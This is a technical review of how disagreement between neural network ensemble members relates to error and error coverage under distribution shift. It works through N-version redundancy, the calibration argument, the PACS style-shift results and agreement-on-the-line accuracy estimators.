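# Does disagreement between ensemble members persist under distribution shift?

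## What disagreement between models can and cannot show

A neural network ensemble is a group of separately trained models that all receive the same input. A system can combine their outputs, often by majority vote, or compare them and treat a mismatch as a sign of an error. Safety engineers use the same idea, called redundancy, when they run several channels that can each do the task alone and check their outputs against each other. A car might use three models to read the same traffic sign and take a vote on what it shows. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) refines this arrangement by giving the less risky models more weight.

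*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts the history of N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed. Separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a vote among the versions decides each output. If the versions fail rarely and independently, the chance that a majority fails together drops exponentially as versions are added. Eckhardt and Lee showed in theory that this independence can't be assumed, and a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson found evidence against it in practice. Bishop later traced some common faults to gaps and ambiguities in the shared specification. Neural networks trained on the same data likewise inherit the same gaps, because the training data acts as their specification. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes training data as in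 effect an encoding of the requirements.

Identical copies of a network are no help here. When Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, presented one image to a trained network 10,000 times, the output never changed, so a second copy could expose a hardware fault and nothing else. Designers therefore make the channels differ on purpose. The usual means are:

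- seeds: the same network starts from different random weights and sees the training examples in a different order;
- data: each model trains on its own sample of the training set, or on differently altered copies of it;
- architecture: the models are networks of different types;
- pretraining: each model starts from a different general-purpose network before it learns the task;
- training objective: the loss, which is the quantity that training minimises, includes a term that rewards the models for differing.

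Only the last of these methods directly trains the models to give different answers. The others change something about the training, and the models' errors may or may not differ as a result. In either case, a designer checks the differences on data much like the training data, but needs them most on data unlike it.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Data from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and data from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). A distribution shift is a change from one to the other. Here x is an input and y is its correct answer. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the standard definitions of three kinds of shift, and a model that diagnoses disease from medical scans can illustrate all three.

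Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, p(x), but not the correct answer for a given input, p(y|x), as when a model is used on older patients than before. Label shift changes the mix of correct answers, p(y), but not what the cases within each class look like, p(x|y), as when a disease becomes more common. Concept shift changes the correct answer for a given input, p(y|x), but not the distribution of inputs, p(x), as when a new hospital grades the same scan on a different scale.

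Real shifts combine several kinds of change. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes a hypothetical prostate cancer model trained on high-resolution research scans of mostly younger men and then used in clinics with weaker scanners. Both the patients and the image quality have changed, and the model may have learned from its training data that image quality predicts cancer. A second model trained on the same data could easily have learned the same thing.

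Disagreement between two models is the share of inputs on which they give different answers, and agreement is the share on which they give the same one. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) stresses that neither figure requires knowing the correct answers, which makes the measure useful for a system already in use. For the same reason, disagreement cannot detect a pure concept shift, in which the correct answers change but the inputs do not. Trained models give the same outputs to the same inputs, so their disagreement would stay the same however many of their answers became wrong, as in the example of the hospital with the new grading scale.

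Label shift changes total disagreement by changing how common each class is. Suppose two models disagree on 2% of healthy patients and 20% of sick ones. If the proportion of sick patients rises from 10% to 30%, total disagreement nearly doubles, from 3.8% to 7.4%, although neither model has become worse on either group. The effect of covariate shift can't be calculated this way because it depends on how the models handle inputs unlike any in their training, which can be found only by experiment.

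### What disagreement consists of

Suppose model 1 is wrong on a share e₁ of the inputs and model 2 on a share e₂. Let B be the share on which both are wrong, and S the share on which both give the same wrong answer, so S ≤ B. Comparing the models' answers cannot reveal these shared errors, because the answers agree.

The models disagree if only model 1 is wrong, which happens on e₁ − B of the inputs; if only model 2 is wrong, on e₂ − B; or if both are wrong in different ways, on B − S. Disagreement D is the sum:

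D = (e₁ − B) + (e₂ − B) + (B − S) = e₁ + e₂ − B − S

If model 2 never errs, then e₂, B and S are all zero and D equals e₁, so model 1's agreement with a perfect classifier is its accuracy. Otherwise, the models' errors increase D and the overlap of those errors reduces it. A shift usually raises both the errors and their overlap.

When there are only two possible answers, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer, so B = S and D = e₁ + e₂ − 2S. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, gives an equivalent relation, in which the average error of two models equals the rate at which both are wrong plus half their disagreement. Kim counts only the inputs that exactly one model gets right as disagreement, so this measure equals D for two classes but can be smaller than D when there are more.

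When there are more classes, two wrong models can give different answers, but they may still give the same one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, the models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. S can therefore be close to B even when there are several wrong answers to choose from. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate on this benchmark, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

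For someone who relies on model 2 to check model 1, the figure that matters is error coverage, the share of model 1's errors on which model 2 disagrees with it:

error coverage of model 1 = (e₁ − S)/e₁ = 1 − S/e₁

Calculating coverage requires S, and calculating S requires the correct answers, which an operator in the field lacks. If both models have the same error rate e, disagreement still puts limits on coverage. Because B is at least S, D = 2e − B − S is at most 2(e − S), and dividing by 2e shows that coverage is at least D/(2e). For two classes, coverage equals D/(2e). Because B is at most e, coverage is also at most D/e. Calculating either limit requires e as well as D.

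Doran and Reif's small networks for handwritten digits, all tested on ordinary ID images, allow a check of the identity. A fully connected network erred on 1.60% of the images and a convolutional one on 0.42%. Both were wrong on 0.25%, a rate derived from their published table, and they gave the same wrong digit on 0.19%. The identity predicts a disagreement of 1.60 + 0.42 − 0.25 − 0.19 = 1.58%, which matches the measured rate. Coverage was 88% for the fully connected network's errors but only 55% for the convolutional network's, because the convolutional network made fewer errors and the shared 0.19% was a larger fraction of them. Two fully connected networks that differed only in numerical precision erred on 1.60% and 1.51% of the images and shared 1.12%, so coverage was less than a third for each. On this one easy task, changing the architecture gave far more coverage than changing the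 precision.

No voting rule can correct an error that every model makes. Nagao and Machida (2026) make this point in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* for detectors and cameras on a simulated vehicle. Under any rule, the system's share of correct detections cannot exceed the share that at least one version gets right. They call this limit "coverage" too, but it is a share of all detections, right and wrong, so a system of accurate models scores high on it even if the models share most of their few errors.

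### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, two binary classifiers each err on 5% of in-distribution inputs, and both err on 1%. After a shift, each errs on 20% of inputs, and both err on 12%.

| | In-distribution | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each model (e) | 5% | 20% |
| Shared errors (S) | 1% | 12% |
| Disagreement (2e − 2S) | 8% | 16% |
| Error coverage (1 − S/e) | 80% | 40% |
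| Errors among the answers on which the models agree | 1.1% | 14.3% |

Disagreement doubled, but the share of model 1's errors that it revealed halved. The errors it missed rose from 10 to 120 per thousand inputs.

Some of this loss would occur even if the two models' errors were independent. They would then err together on e × e of the inputs and, with two classes, coverage would be 1 − e. It would fall from 95% before the shift to 80% after it because the checker is less accurate. The rest of the loss comes from the models' errors becoming more alike. The correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones, rises in the example from 0.16 to 0.50. With independent errors, the models would have disagreed on 32% of the shifted inputs, twice the 16% in the table.

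Disagreement can fall while accuracy drops sharply. If shared errors after the shift were 17% instead of 12%, disagreement would be 6%, lower than on in-distribution data, and coverage would be 15%. An operator watching the disagreement rate would conclude that conditions had improved.

### Three things "persists" can mean

The weakest claim is that the raw rate of disagreement holds or rises under the shift. The example passes this test, but so do many pairs of models that only get worse, because more errors leave more room for differences. Kim's audit of 31,900 small groups drawn from 30 language models illustrates how closely such measures follow ability. The share of questions that at least one of two models missed, averaged over the pairs in each group of three, ranked the groups almost exactly as their average error did (a rank correlation of 0.99). He found that plain disagreement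 was also strongly tied to ability. The rate can also rise when only one model gets worse. If model 2's error rate goes from 5% to 20% while model 1's error rate and the rate of shared errors stay the same, disagreement rises from 8% to 23%.

A stronger claim is that the relation between disagreement and error stays the same under shift, so an operator who knows it from ID data can work out the OOD error rate from disagreement alone. The simplest such relation is a constant ratio. In the example, the ratio of disagreement to error drops from 1.6 to 0.8, so an operator who saw disagreement double and assumed error had doubled too would estimate an error rate of 10% when it was 20%. Baek and colleagues make a claim of this stronger kind when they report that, across many pairs of networks, agreement under shift follows nearly the same line as accuracy.

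Designers of redundant channels usually want coverage, the share of one model's errors that the other exposes by disagreeing, to hold under shift. With two classes and equal error rates, coverage is D/(2e), so a constant ratio of disagreement to error guarantees constant coverage. With more classes, coverage can stay constant while the ratio changes. If each model errs on 20% of the shifted inputs, both are wrong on 12%, and they give the same wrong answer on 4%, then coverage is 80%, as it was before the shift. But disagreement is 24%, only 1.2 times the error rate, so estimating error from the old ratio of 1.6 gives 15%, which is too low.

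The reverse failure is more dangerous. Baek and colleagues describe earlier work in which networks with the same architecture but different training seeds disagreed on ID data about as often as they were wrong. That is ideal for estimating accuracy, but if D = e, coverage can be anywhere from 50% to 100%, and with two classes it is exactly 50%.

### A batch of data and a single input

That last case also shows the difference between two tasks that *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) treats separately: estimating a model's accuracy on a batch of unlabelled inputs, and finding the inputs it gets wrong. Suppose two models choose between two possible answers. Each is wrong on 20% of a batch, and both are wrong on 10% of it. They disagree on 20% of the inputs, which exactly matches each model's error rate. But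 the models agree on half of model 1's errors, and model 1 is right on half of the inputs where they disagree. These two groups are the same size, so they cancel in the estimate, even though disagreement doesn't identify which inputs model 1 gets wrong.

Chen and colleagues require a second, "check" model to agree with the first model where the first is right and disagree where it is wrong. They argue that the first condition usually holds roughly, because both models learn from the same data. The second fails whenever the check model makes similar mistakes, and the first model's accuracy then looks better than it is. The check model can meet the second condition by being right, which is plausible if, say, the training images show sunny days and the new ones rain. For an object that appears nowhere in the training data, an ensemble can still meet it if its members' wrong answers vary so much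 that most members disagree with the first model.

A change in the disagreement rate also takes time to detect. At the rates in the table, 25 inputs produce two disagreements on average before the shift and four after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) builds monitors for a simulated aircraft that taxis using a camera. These monitors don't use disagreement, but they also accumulate evidence over a stream of inputs. They took about 15 iterations on average to detect a degraded sensor and about 22 to detect an unfamiliar airport.

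Some shifts barely change a model's outputs, however long one waits. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) detected only 25% of scanner changes with 250 mammography examinations when they compared the distribution of one model's outputs. They detected at least 80% when they compared features of the images, provided that a trained network extracted the features. Disagreement is also computed from outputs, so it probably misses similar shifts, though a new scanner that leaves every answer correct may not deserve an alarm.

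If an input has one correct answer and two models disagree on it, at least one of them is wrong, with or without a distribution shift. The disagreement does not show which one. With two classes and equal error rates, model 1 is wrong in exactly half of the disagreements, both before and after the shift. Agreement, however, can become less reliable after a shift. In the worked example, about one in 92 of the answers on which both models agreed was wrong on ID data, compared with about one in seven after the shift, and the operator cannot tell from a single input which rate applies.

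## Repeated training runs of one network, tested on new image styles

The easiest way to get a second set of predictions is to train the same network again with different random choices. Nakkiran and Bansal reported in 2020 that two networks trained this way, on separate data samples of the same size, disagree on new inputs about as often as each is wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found nearly the same when both networks learn from identical data. This is the case D = e from the previous section, although the identity in that section allows two networks with error rate e to disagree on any share of inputs from 0 to 2e.

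Jiang and colleagues trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and on SVHN (photographed house numbers), varying settings such as network width and learning rate. For pairs trained on separate data, test error was typically 0.9 to 1 times the disagreement. For pairs that differed only in their starting weights or in the order of the examples, it was 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement. A single pair gave a fair estimate of the error. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, that estimate was off by 11% of the error rate on average, and averaging over four pairs reduced this to 3%.

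### Why calibration makes the two rates equal

Jiang and colleagues attribute the equality to calibration, the match between an ensemble's stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose the same training procedure is run a very large number of times. An answer's vote share on an input is the fraction of runs that give that answer. With ten classes, each input has ten candidate answers, whose vote shares add up to 1, and exactly one is correct. Let N(q) be the average number of candidates per input with vote share q, and R(q) the average number of those that are correct.

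The network from a random run gives the correct answer with a probability equal to that answer's vote share. Each correct candidate with share q therefore adds q to the expected accuracy:

1 − e = Σ q · R(q), summed over all values of q

Two independent runs both give a particular answer with probability q × q. Agreement counts every candidate, right or wrong:

1 − D = Σ q² · N(q)

Class-aggregated calibration is the condition that, among all candidates with vote share q, whatever their class, a fraction q is correct. In symbols, R(q) = q · N(q) for every q. Substituting this into the first equation gives

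1 − e = Σ q · q · N(q) = Σ q² · N(q) = 1 − D

and so D = e. If vote shares vary continuously, integrals replace the sums. The original proof fills several pages with such integrals. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, showed that a few lines of probability theory are enough. *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) reaches the same equality through the variance of the runs' predictions.

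If 80% of runs label each image in a group "cat" and 20% label it "dog", two runs disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the images. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of the images are cats. A single run then mislabels 20% of the cats and 80% of the dogs, which is also 32% of all the images. If only 60% of the images with this vote are cats after a shift, two runs still disagree on 32% of them, but each run mislabels 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44%.

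Subtracting the second equation from the first measures the damage when calibration fails:

D − e = Σ q · (R(q) − q · N(q))

Since q is at most 1, the gap between disagreement and error is at most the sum of the absolute differences |R(q) − q · N(q)|. Jiang and colleagues call this sum the class-aggregated calibration error.

If the ensemble is exactly calibrated, an answer that every run gives (q = 1) must be correct, so the runs can't all make the same error on an input. Calibration is sufficient for the disagreement rate D to equal the error rate e, but it isn't necessary, because overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others. Finding D close to e on a labelled test set therefore doesn't prove that the ensemble is calibrated.

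The theorem also concerns an average over all possible training runs, so it doesn't explain why a single pair's disagreement comes so close to the test error. Two-model ensembles are badly calibrated, yet their disagreement varies little from pair to pair. Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, describe the reason as an open problem.

With two classes, D = e means a coverage of one half. In that case, two runs that are each wrong on 5% of inputs are both wrong on 2.5% of them, ten times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent.

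### Changing the seed or changing the data

Jiang and colleagues isolated each source of randomness by training 100 copies of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, with 10,000 images per copy. They tested the copies on in-distribution images.

| What differs between runs | Test error | Disagreement | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sample and starting weights | 67.9% | 69.5% | 0.13 |
| Data sample only | 68.2% | 69.8% | 0.14 |
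| Starting weights only | 68.1% | 59.5% | 0.38 |
| Order of examples only | 67.9% | 58.8% | 0.39 |

On CIFAR-100, disagreement slightly exceeded error when the data sample changed between runs. When only the starting weights or the data order changed, disagreement was about nine points below error, and the calibration error was almost three times as large. The same comparison on CIFAR-10 gave a shortfall of about three points on an error of 34%. Jiang and colleagues emphasise how similar the sources of randomness are, but using two seeds to estimate the error on CIFAR-100 would have given 59% when it was 68%.

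The shortfall probably comes from the shared data, which can lead both runs to make the same mistakes. Two later papers also find that the data sample has an effect separate from the randomness of training. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025), two copies of a deep network trained on separate halves of the data reached different solutions even though the training noise was identical. Accuracy dropped sharply at weights partway between the two solutions. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) examined how often a model's predictions change when it is retrained on a different sample. Bagging, which combines models trained on resampled data, reduced these changes in every replication, while an ordinary ensemble of different seeds did not reduce them consistently.

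### Photos, art, cartoons and sketches

To test networks under distribution shift, Jiang and colleagues used PACS, a set of images in four styles (photos, art, cartoons and sketches) that share seven classes. They trained five pairs of 50-layer networks on each style and tested every pair on all four. Both networks in a pair learned from the same 80% of the images but differed in their starting weights, the order of the examples and the random alterations applied to the images.

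The networks started from random weights in one version of the experiment and from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, in the other. The pretrained networks initially differed only in their final layer. The table gives the results for the pretrained networks. The gap is error minus disagreement, calculated from the unrounded rates.

| Trained on | Tested on | Error | Disagreement | Gap (points) |
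|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | Photos | 2.5% | 3.2% | −0.8 |
| Photos | Art | 33.2% | 26.5% | 6.7 |
| Photos | Cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% | 46.2 |
| Photos | Sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% | 46.8 |
| Art | Art | 5.2% | 6.9% | −1.7 |
| Art | Photos | 5.1% | 5.9% | −0.8 |
| Art | Cartoons | 32.3% | 25.2% | 7.1 |
| Art | Sketches | 38.7% | 36.4% | 2.3 |
| Cartoons | Cartoons | 3.0% | 3.8% | −0.8 |
| Cartoons | Photos | 13.6% | 13.3% | 0.3 |
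| Cartoons | Art | 25.6% | 25.3% | 0.2 |
| Cartoons | Sketches | 26.7% | 24.0% | 2.7 |
| Sketches | Sketches | 4.4% | 4.6% | −0.2 |
| Sketches | Photos | 52.0% | 29.1% | 23.0 |
| Sketches | Art | 51.9% | 41.4% | 10.4 |
| Sketches | Cartoons | 30.6% | 25.6% | 5.1 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that disagreement approximately equals error for every pretrained case except photos to cartoons, photos to sketches, and sketches to photos. That is generous for sketches to art, where the gap is ten points. Disagreement exceeded error in all four tests on the training style but fell below it in 11 of the 12 tests on a new style, so estimating error from disagreement would usually have given too low a figure after the shift.

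Disagreement worked better as a warning sign. It rose to more than three times its level on the training style in 11 of the 12 shifts. The exception was art to photos, where it fell slightly and the error rate hardly changed. However, the size of the rise was a poor guide to how much the error rate increased. Networks trained on photos disagreed less on cartoons than on art, although they were wrong twice as often on cartoons. In seven of the 12 shifts, disagreement was between 21% and 27%, while error ranged from 26% to 72%.

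The gap between the error rate e and the disagreement rate D also sets a minimum for shared errors. Two runs agree on a share 1 − D of the images, but both can be right on at most 1 − e, so they give the same wrong answer on at least e − D. For networks trained on photos and tested on cartoons, that is at least 46% of the images. By the limits in the previous section, a second run exposed at least 66% of the first run's errors on photos, but only 16% to 31% on cartoons. A designer who had measured coverage only on photos would not have foreseen this drop.

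Jiang and colleagues had expected pretraining to make the networks disagree too rarely, since both would rely on the same features. In most cases, it instead brought the disagreement rate closer to the error rate. When networks were trained on cartoons and tested on art, those without pretraining misclassified 69% of the images and disagreed on 42%, a gap of 27 points, while the pretrained networks had almost no gap. But when networks were trained on photos and tested on cartoons, pretraining widened the gap from 29 points to 46, perhaps because the pretrained networks had seen photos in both stages of their training.

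The experiment is small, and Jiang and colleagues call these observations preliminary. Each row is based on ten networks, and the disagreement rate for networks trained on photos and tested on sketches had a standard deviation of 13.5 points.

### Checking calibration takes labels

Kirsch and Gal's reply argues that using the theorem on new data is circular. An operator can trust the equality there only if the ensemble is calibrated on those data, and checking calibration requires the correct answers, which the operator could use to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after reading a preprint of the reply, though they think calibration may be safe to assume on in-distribution data.

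Kirsch and Gal tested the assumption that calibration measured on old data carries over to new data, using 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They ranked the test images by how much the networks disagreed on them, then measured calibration on progressively larger sets, starting with the images of least disagreement. Calibration error grew as images with more disagreement were added, even on CIFAR-10's own test images. It was worse overall on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 images with shrunken ImageNet images of the same ten classes. The theorem's bound is therefore loosest where disagreement is high, which is where an operator most needs it. For the pretrained PACS networks moved from photos to cartoons, the calibration error was 1.07, which makes the bound useless because the gap it limits can never exceed 1.

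The same experiment also supported using disagreement to estimate error. As more disputed images were included, the gap between error and disagreement levelled off, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. Kirsch and Gal conclude that this pattern is real but that the proposed calibration measures do not explain it. Without an explanation, an operator cannot predict which shifts will preserve the pattern, and the PACS results include some that do not.

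Kirsch and Gal also show that the expected disagreement equals the error rate implied by the ensemble's own vote shares. The same theorem holds for a single network whose stated probabilities are calibrated. Comparing two runs is therefore another way to measure the training procedure's confidence, not an independent check on it, and it fails when the procedure is confidently wrong.

A related measure has the same problem. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) measured how often a single image model changes its answer when the image is altered slightly. The average rate was 1% to 9%, almost always below the error rate, because many wrong answers were stable. One common cause of these stable errors was a change in the mix of classes, which led models to predict the majority classes confidently and consistently. The gap between the rate of changed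 answers and the error rate did not predict how much accuracy a model lost under shift.

Other researchers have looked for guarantees that do not depend on the ensemble's calibration. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a condition on how much a model disagrees with each candidate in a chosen class of models. On the new inputs, this disagreement may exceed the candidate's error on the training data by only a small margin. Unlike calibration, this condition depends only on the labelled training distribution and the unlabelled new inputs.

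## Agreement-on-the-line across image benchmarks

The PACS experiments used five pairs of networks for each training style, too few to show whether disagreement follows error by a general rule. Finding such a rule takes hundreds of models, and researchers found one for accuracy first. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models on one dataset and plotted each model's accuracy on held-out images from that dataset against its accuracy on images from a shifted one. For many shifts, the points fell close to a straight line.

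The line is straight only after a change of scale. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a plot of raw percentages has to bend near the top. Miller and colleagues therefore passed both accuracies through the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. On this scale the relation is

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

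where the slope a and the bias b depend on the shift but hardly at all on the model. The experiments covered more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and logistic regression to vision transformers. Across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs that other researchers collected by the original recipe, the line had an R² of 0.995. (R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.) Across 162 models on fMoW, a set of satellite images in which the test images come from later years, it was 0.984. Changing a model's settings, stopping its training early or giving it only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images moved it along the line and not off it.

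Some shifts broke the pattern. Camelyon17 is a set of tissue patches, some with tumour and some without, and its shifted images come from a hospital that supplied no training images. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the shifted images. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Adding plain Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 test images also gave a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance (the pattern of correlations between pixels) as the images.

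Researchers have not settled why so many different models should fall on the same line. Mania and Sra (2020) proposed two conditions that produce it, as summarised in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022). Inputs must have similar probabilities of occurring in both distributions, and a model must rarely be right where a more accurate model is wrong. The second condition would be a problem for a designer of redundant channels. If it held strictly, a weaker checker could expose a stronger model's errors only by making a different mistake on the same input, which is impossible with two classes.

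### Agreement between pairs of networks

An operator cannot draw the accuracy line for a new shift without labels for the new images. Baek and colleagues plotted agreement instead of accuracy. Each point is a pair of networks, placed by how often the two agree on ID images and on OOD images. They covered more than 20 shifts, mostly with networks from Miller and colleagues' collection. The CIFAR-10 part held 467 networks of 36 architectures. For ImageNet, they took about 50 networks from a public library.

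They report three regularities, which together they call agreement-on-the-line:

- where ID and OOD accuracy follow a line closely (an R² of at least 0.95), ID and OOD agreement do too;
- the two lines then have almost the same slope and bias;
- where accuracy follows a line poorly (an R² of 0.75 or less), so does agreement.

The thresholds are only for sorting the eight shifts in the table below. Across the wider set of shifts, the two lines gradually got closer as the fit improved.

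| Shift | Accuracy: slope | bias | R² | Agreement: slope | bias | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs) | 0.842 | −0.216 | 0.999 | 0.857 | −0.205 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (new photographs) | 0.768 | −0.287 | 0.999 | 0.839 | −0.226 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 0.946 | −0.309 | 0.997 | 0.972 | −0.274 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10C Fog (artificial fog) | 0.834 | −0.228 | 0.995 | 0.870 | −0.239 | 0.996 |
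| CIFAR-10C Snow (artificial snow) | 0.762 | −0.289 | 0.974 | 0.766 | −0.266 | 0.974 |
| fMoW (later satellite images) | 0.952 | −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954 | −0.121 | 0.995 |
| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | 0.373 | 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.381 | 0.075 | 0.226 |
| iWildCam (new camera traps) | 0.700 | −0.037 | 0.738 | 0.411 | −0.094 | 0.424 |

To test whether the slopes match, Baek and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of ten networks for each of the first six shifts and computed the difference between the two slopes in each subset. For five shifts, the 95% interval of the differences included zero. For the sixth, CIFAR-10.2, it ran from −0.120 to −0.030, so the agreement line is steeper than the accuracy line there. An interval that includes zero is only limited evidence that the slopes match, because subsets of ten networks give wide intervals. The fog interval reached −0.077, and a slope gap of that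 size with the same bias would move an estimate near 88% by about 2.5 points. The agreement slope is also higher than the accuracy slope for all six shifts, even where the gap is tiny.

On Camelyon17 the slopes nearly coincide, but this means little because the lines account for only about a quarter of the variation. On iWildCam, a set of animal photographs from automatic cameras, the slopes are far apart. This may be partly because the table pools networks pretrained on ImageNet with networks trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues found that the two groups followed different lines on iWildCam, with an R² of 0.881 for the pretrained networks and 0.536 for the others.

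Baek and colleagues also paired networks of different architectures, and snapshots from different moments of a single training run. Agreement does not have to equal accuracy in either case, but the agreement and accuracy lines still match, even for pairs of inaccurate networks. The equality of disagreement and error between runs of one network therefore does not explain these results. The lines match only for neural networks. When Baek and colleagues repeated the fog experiment with linear models, kernel machines, nearest neighbours, random forests and boosted classifiers, pairing each model with others of its own family, the accuracies of all these models fell on the same line as those of the networks. The agreement of several families also followed a line, but its slope and bias differed from those of the accuracy line. Results on CIFAR-10.2 and fMoW were similar, except that random-feature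 models (which train only a final linear layer on fixed random features) came close to matching on some shifts, including CIFAR-10.2.

### What the fog line implies for coverage

For a network that is 95% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, or 1.645 on the probit scale, the table's accuracy line for fog gives 0.834 × 1.645 − 0.228 = 1.144, or 87.4%. For two such networks that agree on 95% of ordinary images, the agreement line gives 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.192, or 88.3%. Under fog, the error rate rises from 5% to 12.6% and disagreement from 5% to 11.7%.

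The lower bound that disagreement sets on coverage, D/(2e), falls only slightly, from 50% on ordinary images to 46% in fog. The same calculation for the other CIFAR-10 shifts, again starting from 95% accuracy and 95% agreement, gives these results:

| Shift | Error after the shift | Disagreement after the shift | Floor on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 12.1% | 11.4% | 47% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 16.4% | 12.4% | 38% |
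| Fog | 12.6% | 11.7% | 46% |
| Snow | 16.7% | 16.0% | 48% |

These losses are mild compared with those of the PACS networks that moved from photos to cartoons, whose coverage could not have exceeded 31%. The CIFAR-10.2 result shows that even a small mismatch between the lines can reduce coverage. Missed errors can also become more common while the floor on coverage stays steady. When coverage is at its floor, the two networks give the same wrong answer on 2.5% of ordinary images and 6.8% of foggy ones.

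Coverage could also be well above this floor. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so coverage in fog could be anywhere from 46% to 92%. It could start near the top of its range and end near the bottom even if every point in the plot stayed exactly on its line.

The lower bound on coverage falls more for pairs that start with more disagreement than error. Suppose two networks are each 95% accurate but agree on only 93% of ordinary images, so their coverage is at least 70%. In fog, the agreement line predicts that they agree on 85.2% of images. They then disagree on 14.8% while each errs on 12.6%, and the lower bound drops to 59%. For an equally accurate pair that agrees on 97% of ordinary images, the bound is 30% before the fog and 32% in it. If the lines hold, a shift of this kind therefore makes unusual pairs more like typical ones, and some of the extra diversity measured on ordinary images disappears.

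### Estimating accuracy without labels

Baek and colleagues used the matching lines to estimate a network's accuracy on new images for which nobody has the answers. Their simpler estimator, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. Measure the ID accuracy of each network in a collection on labelled images.
2. For every pair of networks, measure agreement on the ID images and on the new, unlabelled ones.
3. Convert the agreements to the probit scale and fit a straight line by least squares, which gives a slope a and a bias b.
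4. Put each network's ID accuracy into the line and convert the result back to a percentage.

ALine-S uses the new images only to fit the line. It ignores how the particular network behaves on them. ALine-D replaces the last step in order to use that information. If accuracy and agreement lie on the same line, the bias b can be replaced by its value for one pair of networks, h and h′. With z for the probit of a network's accuracy, this gives

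½ [z_OOD(h) + z_OOD(h′)] = Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) + a · ( ½ [z_ID(h) + z_ID(h′)] − Φ⁻¹(ID agreement) )

The right-hand side can be measured without new labels. The left-hand side is the average of two unknowns, so one pair of networks is not enough to solve for either. Three networks give three equations, which is enough. If y_AB, y_AC and y_BC are the right-hand sides for the three pairs, then z_OOD(A) = y_AB + y_AC − y_BC, and the same arithmetic gives B and C. In general, n networks give n(n − 1)/2 equations in n unknowns, and least squares finds the best fit.

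The bracket on the right corrects for pairs that agree more or less often than they are right. When ID agreement equals ID accuracy, the bracket is zero and the formula estimates accuracy on the new images as the agreement on them. For the two networks above, which agreed on 93% of ordinary images and 85.2% of foggy ones, the correction adds 0.870 × (1.645 − 1.476) = 0.147 on the probit scale, which raises the estimate from 85.2% to 88.3%. The accuracy line gives 87.4%.

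Baek and colleagues compared both estimators with methods that use a single network's confidence, and with raw agreement, which takes a pair's agreement on the new images as an estimate of their average accuracy. Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) sets a cut-off so that the share of ID images below it equals the ID error rate, then estimates accuracy as the share of new images above it. DOC-Feat adjusts the ID accuracy by the change in average confidence between the two sets of images. The table gives each method's mean absolute error in percentage points.

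| Shift | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | DOC-Feat | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 3.87 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 7.64 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 11.50 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10C Fog | 1.45 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 3.93 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10C Snow | 1.32 | 1.97 | 1.31 | 5.49 | 2.57 |
| CIFAR-10C Saturate | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 1.51 | 4.14 |
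| fMoW | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 2.60 | 8.99 |
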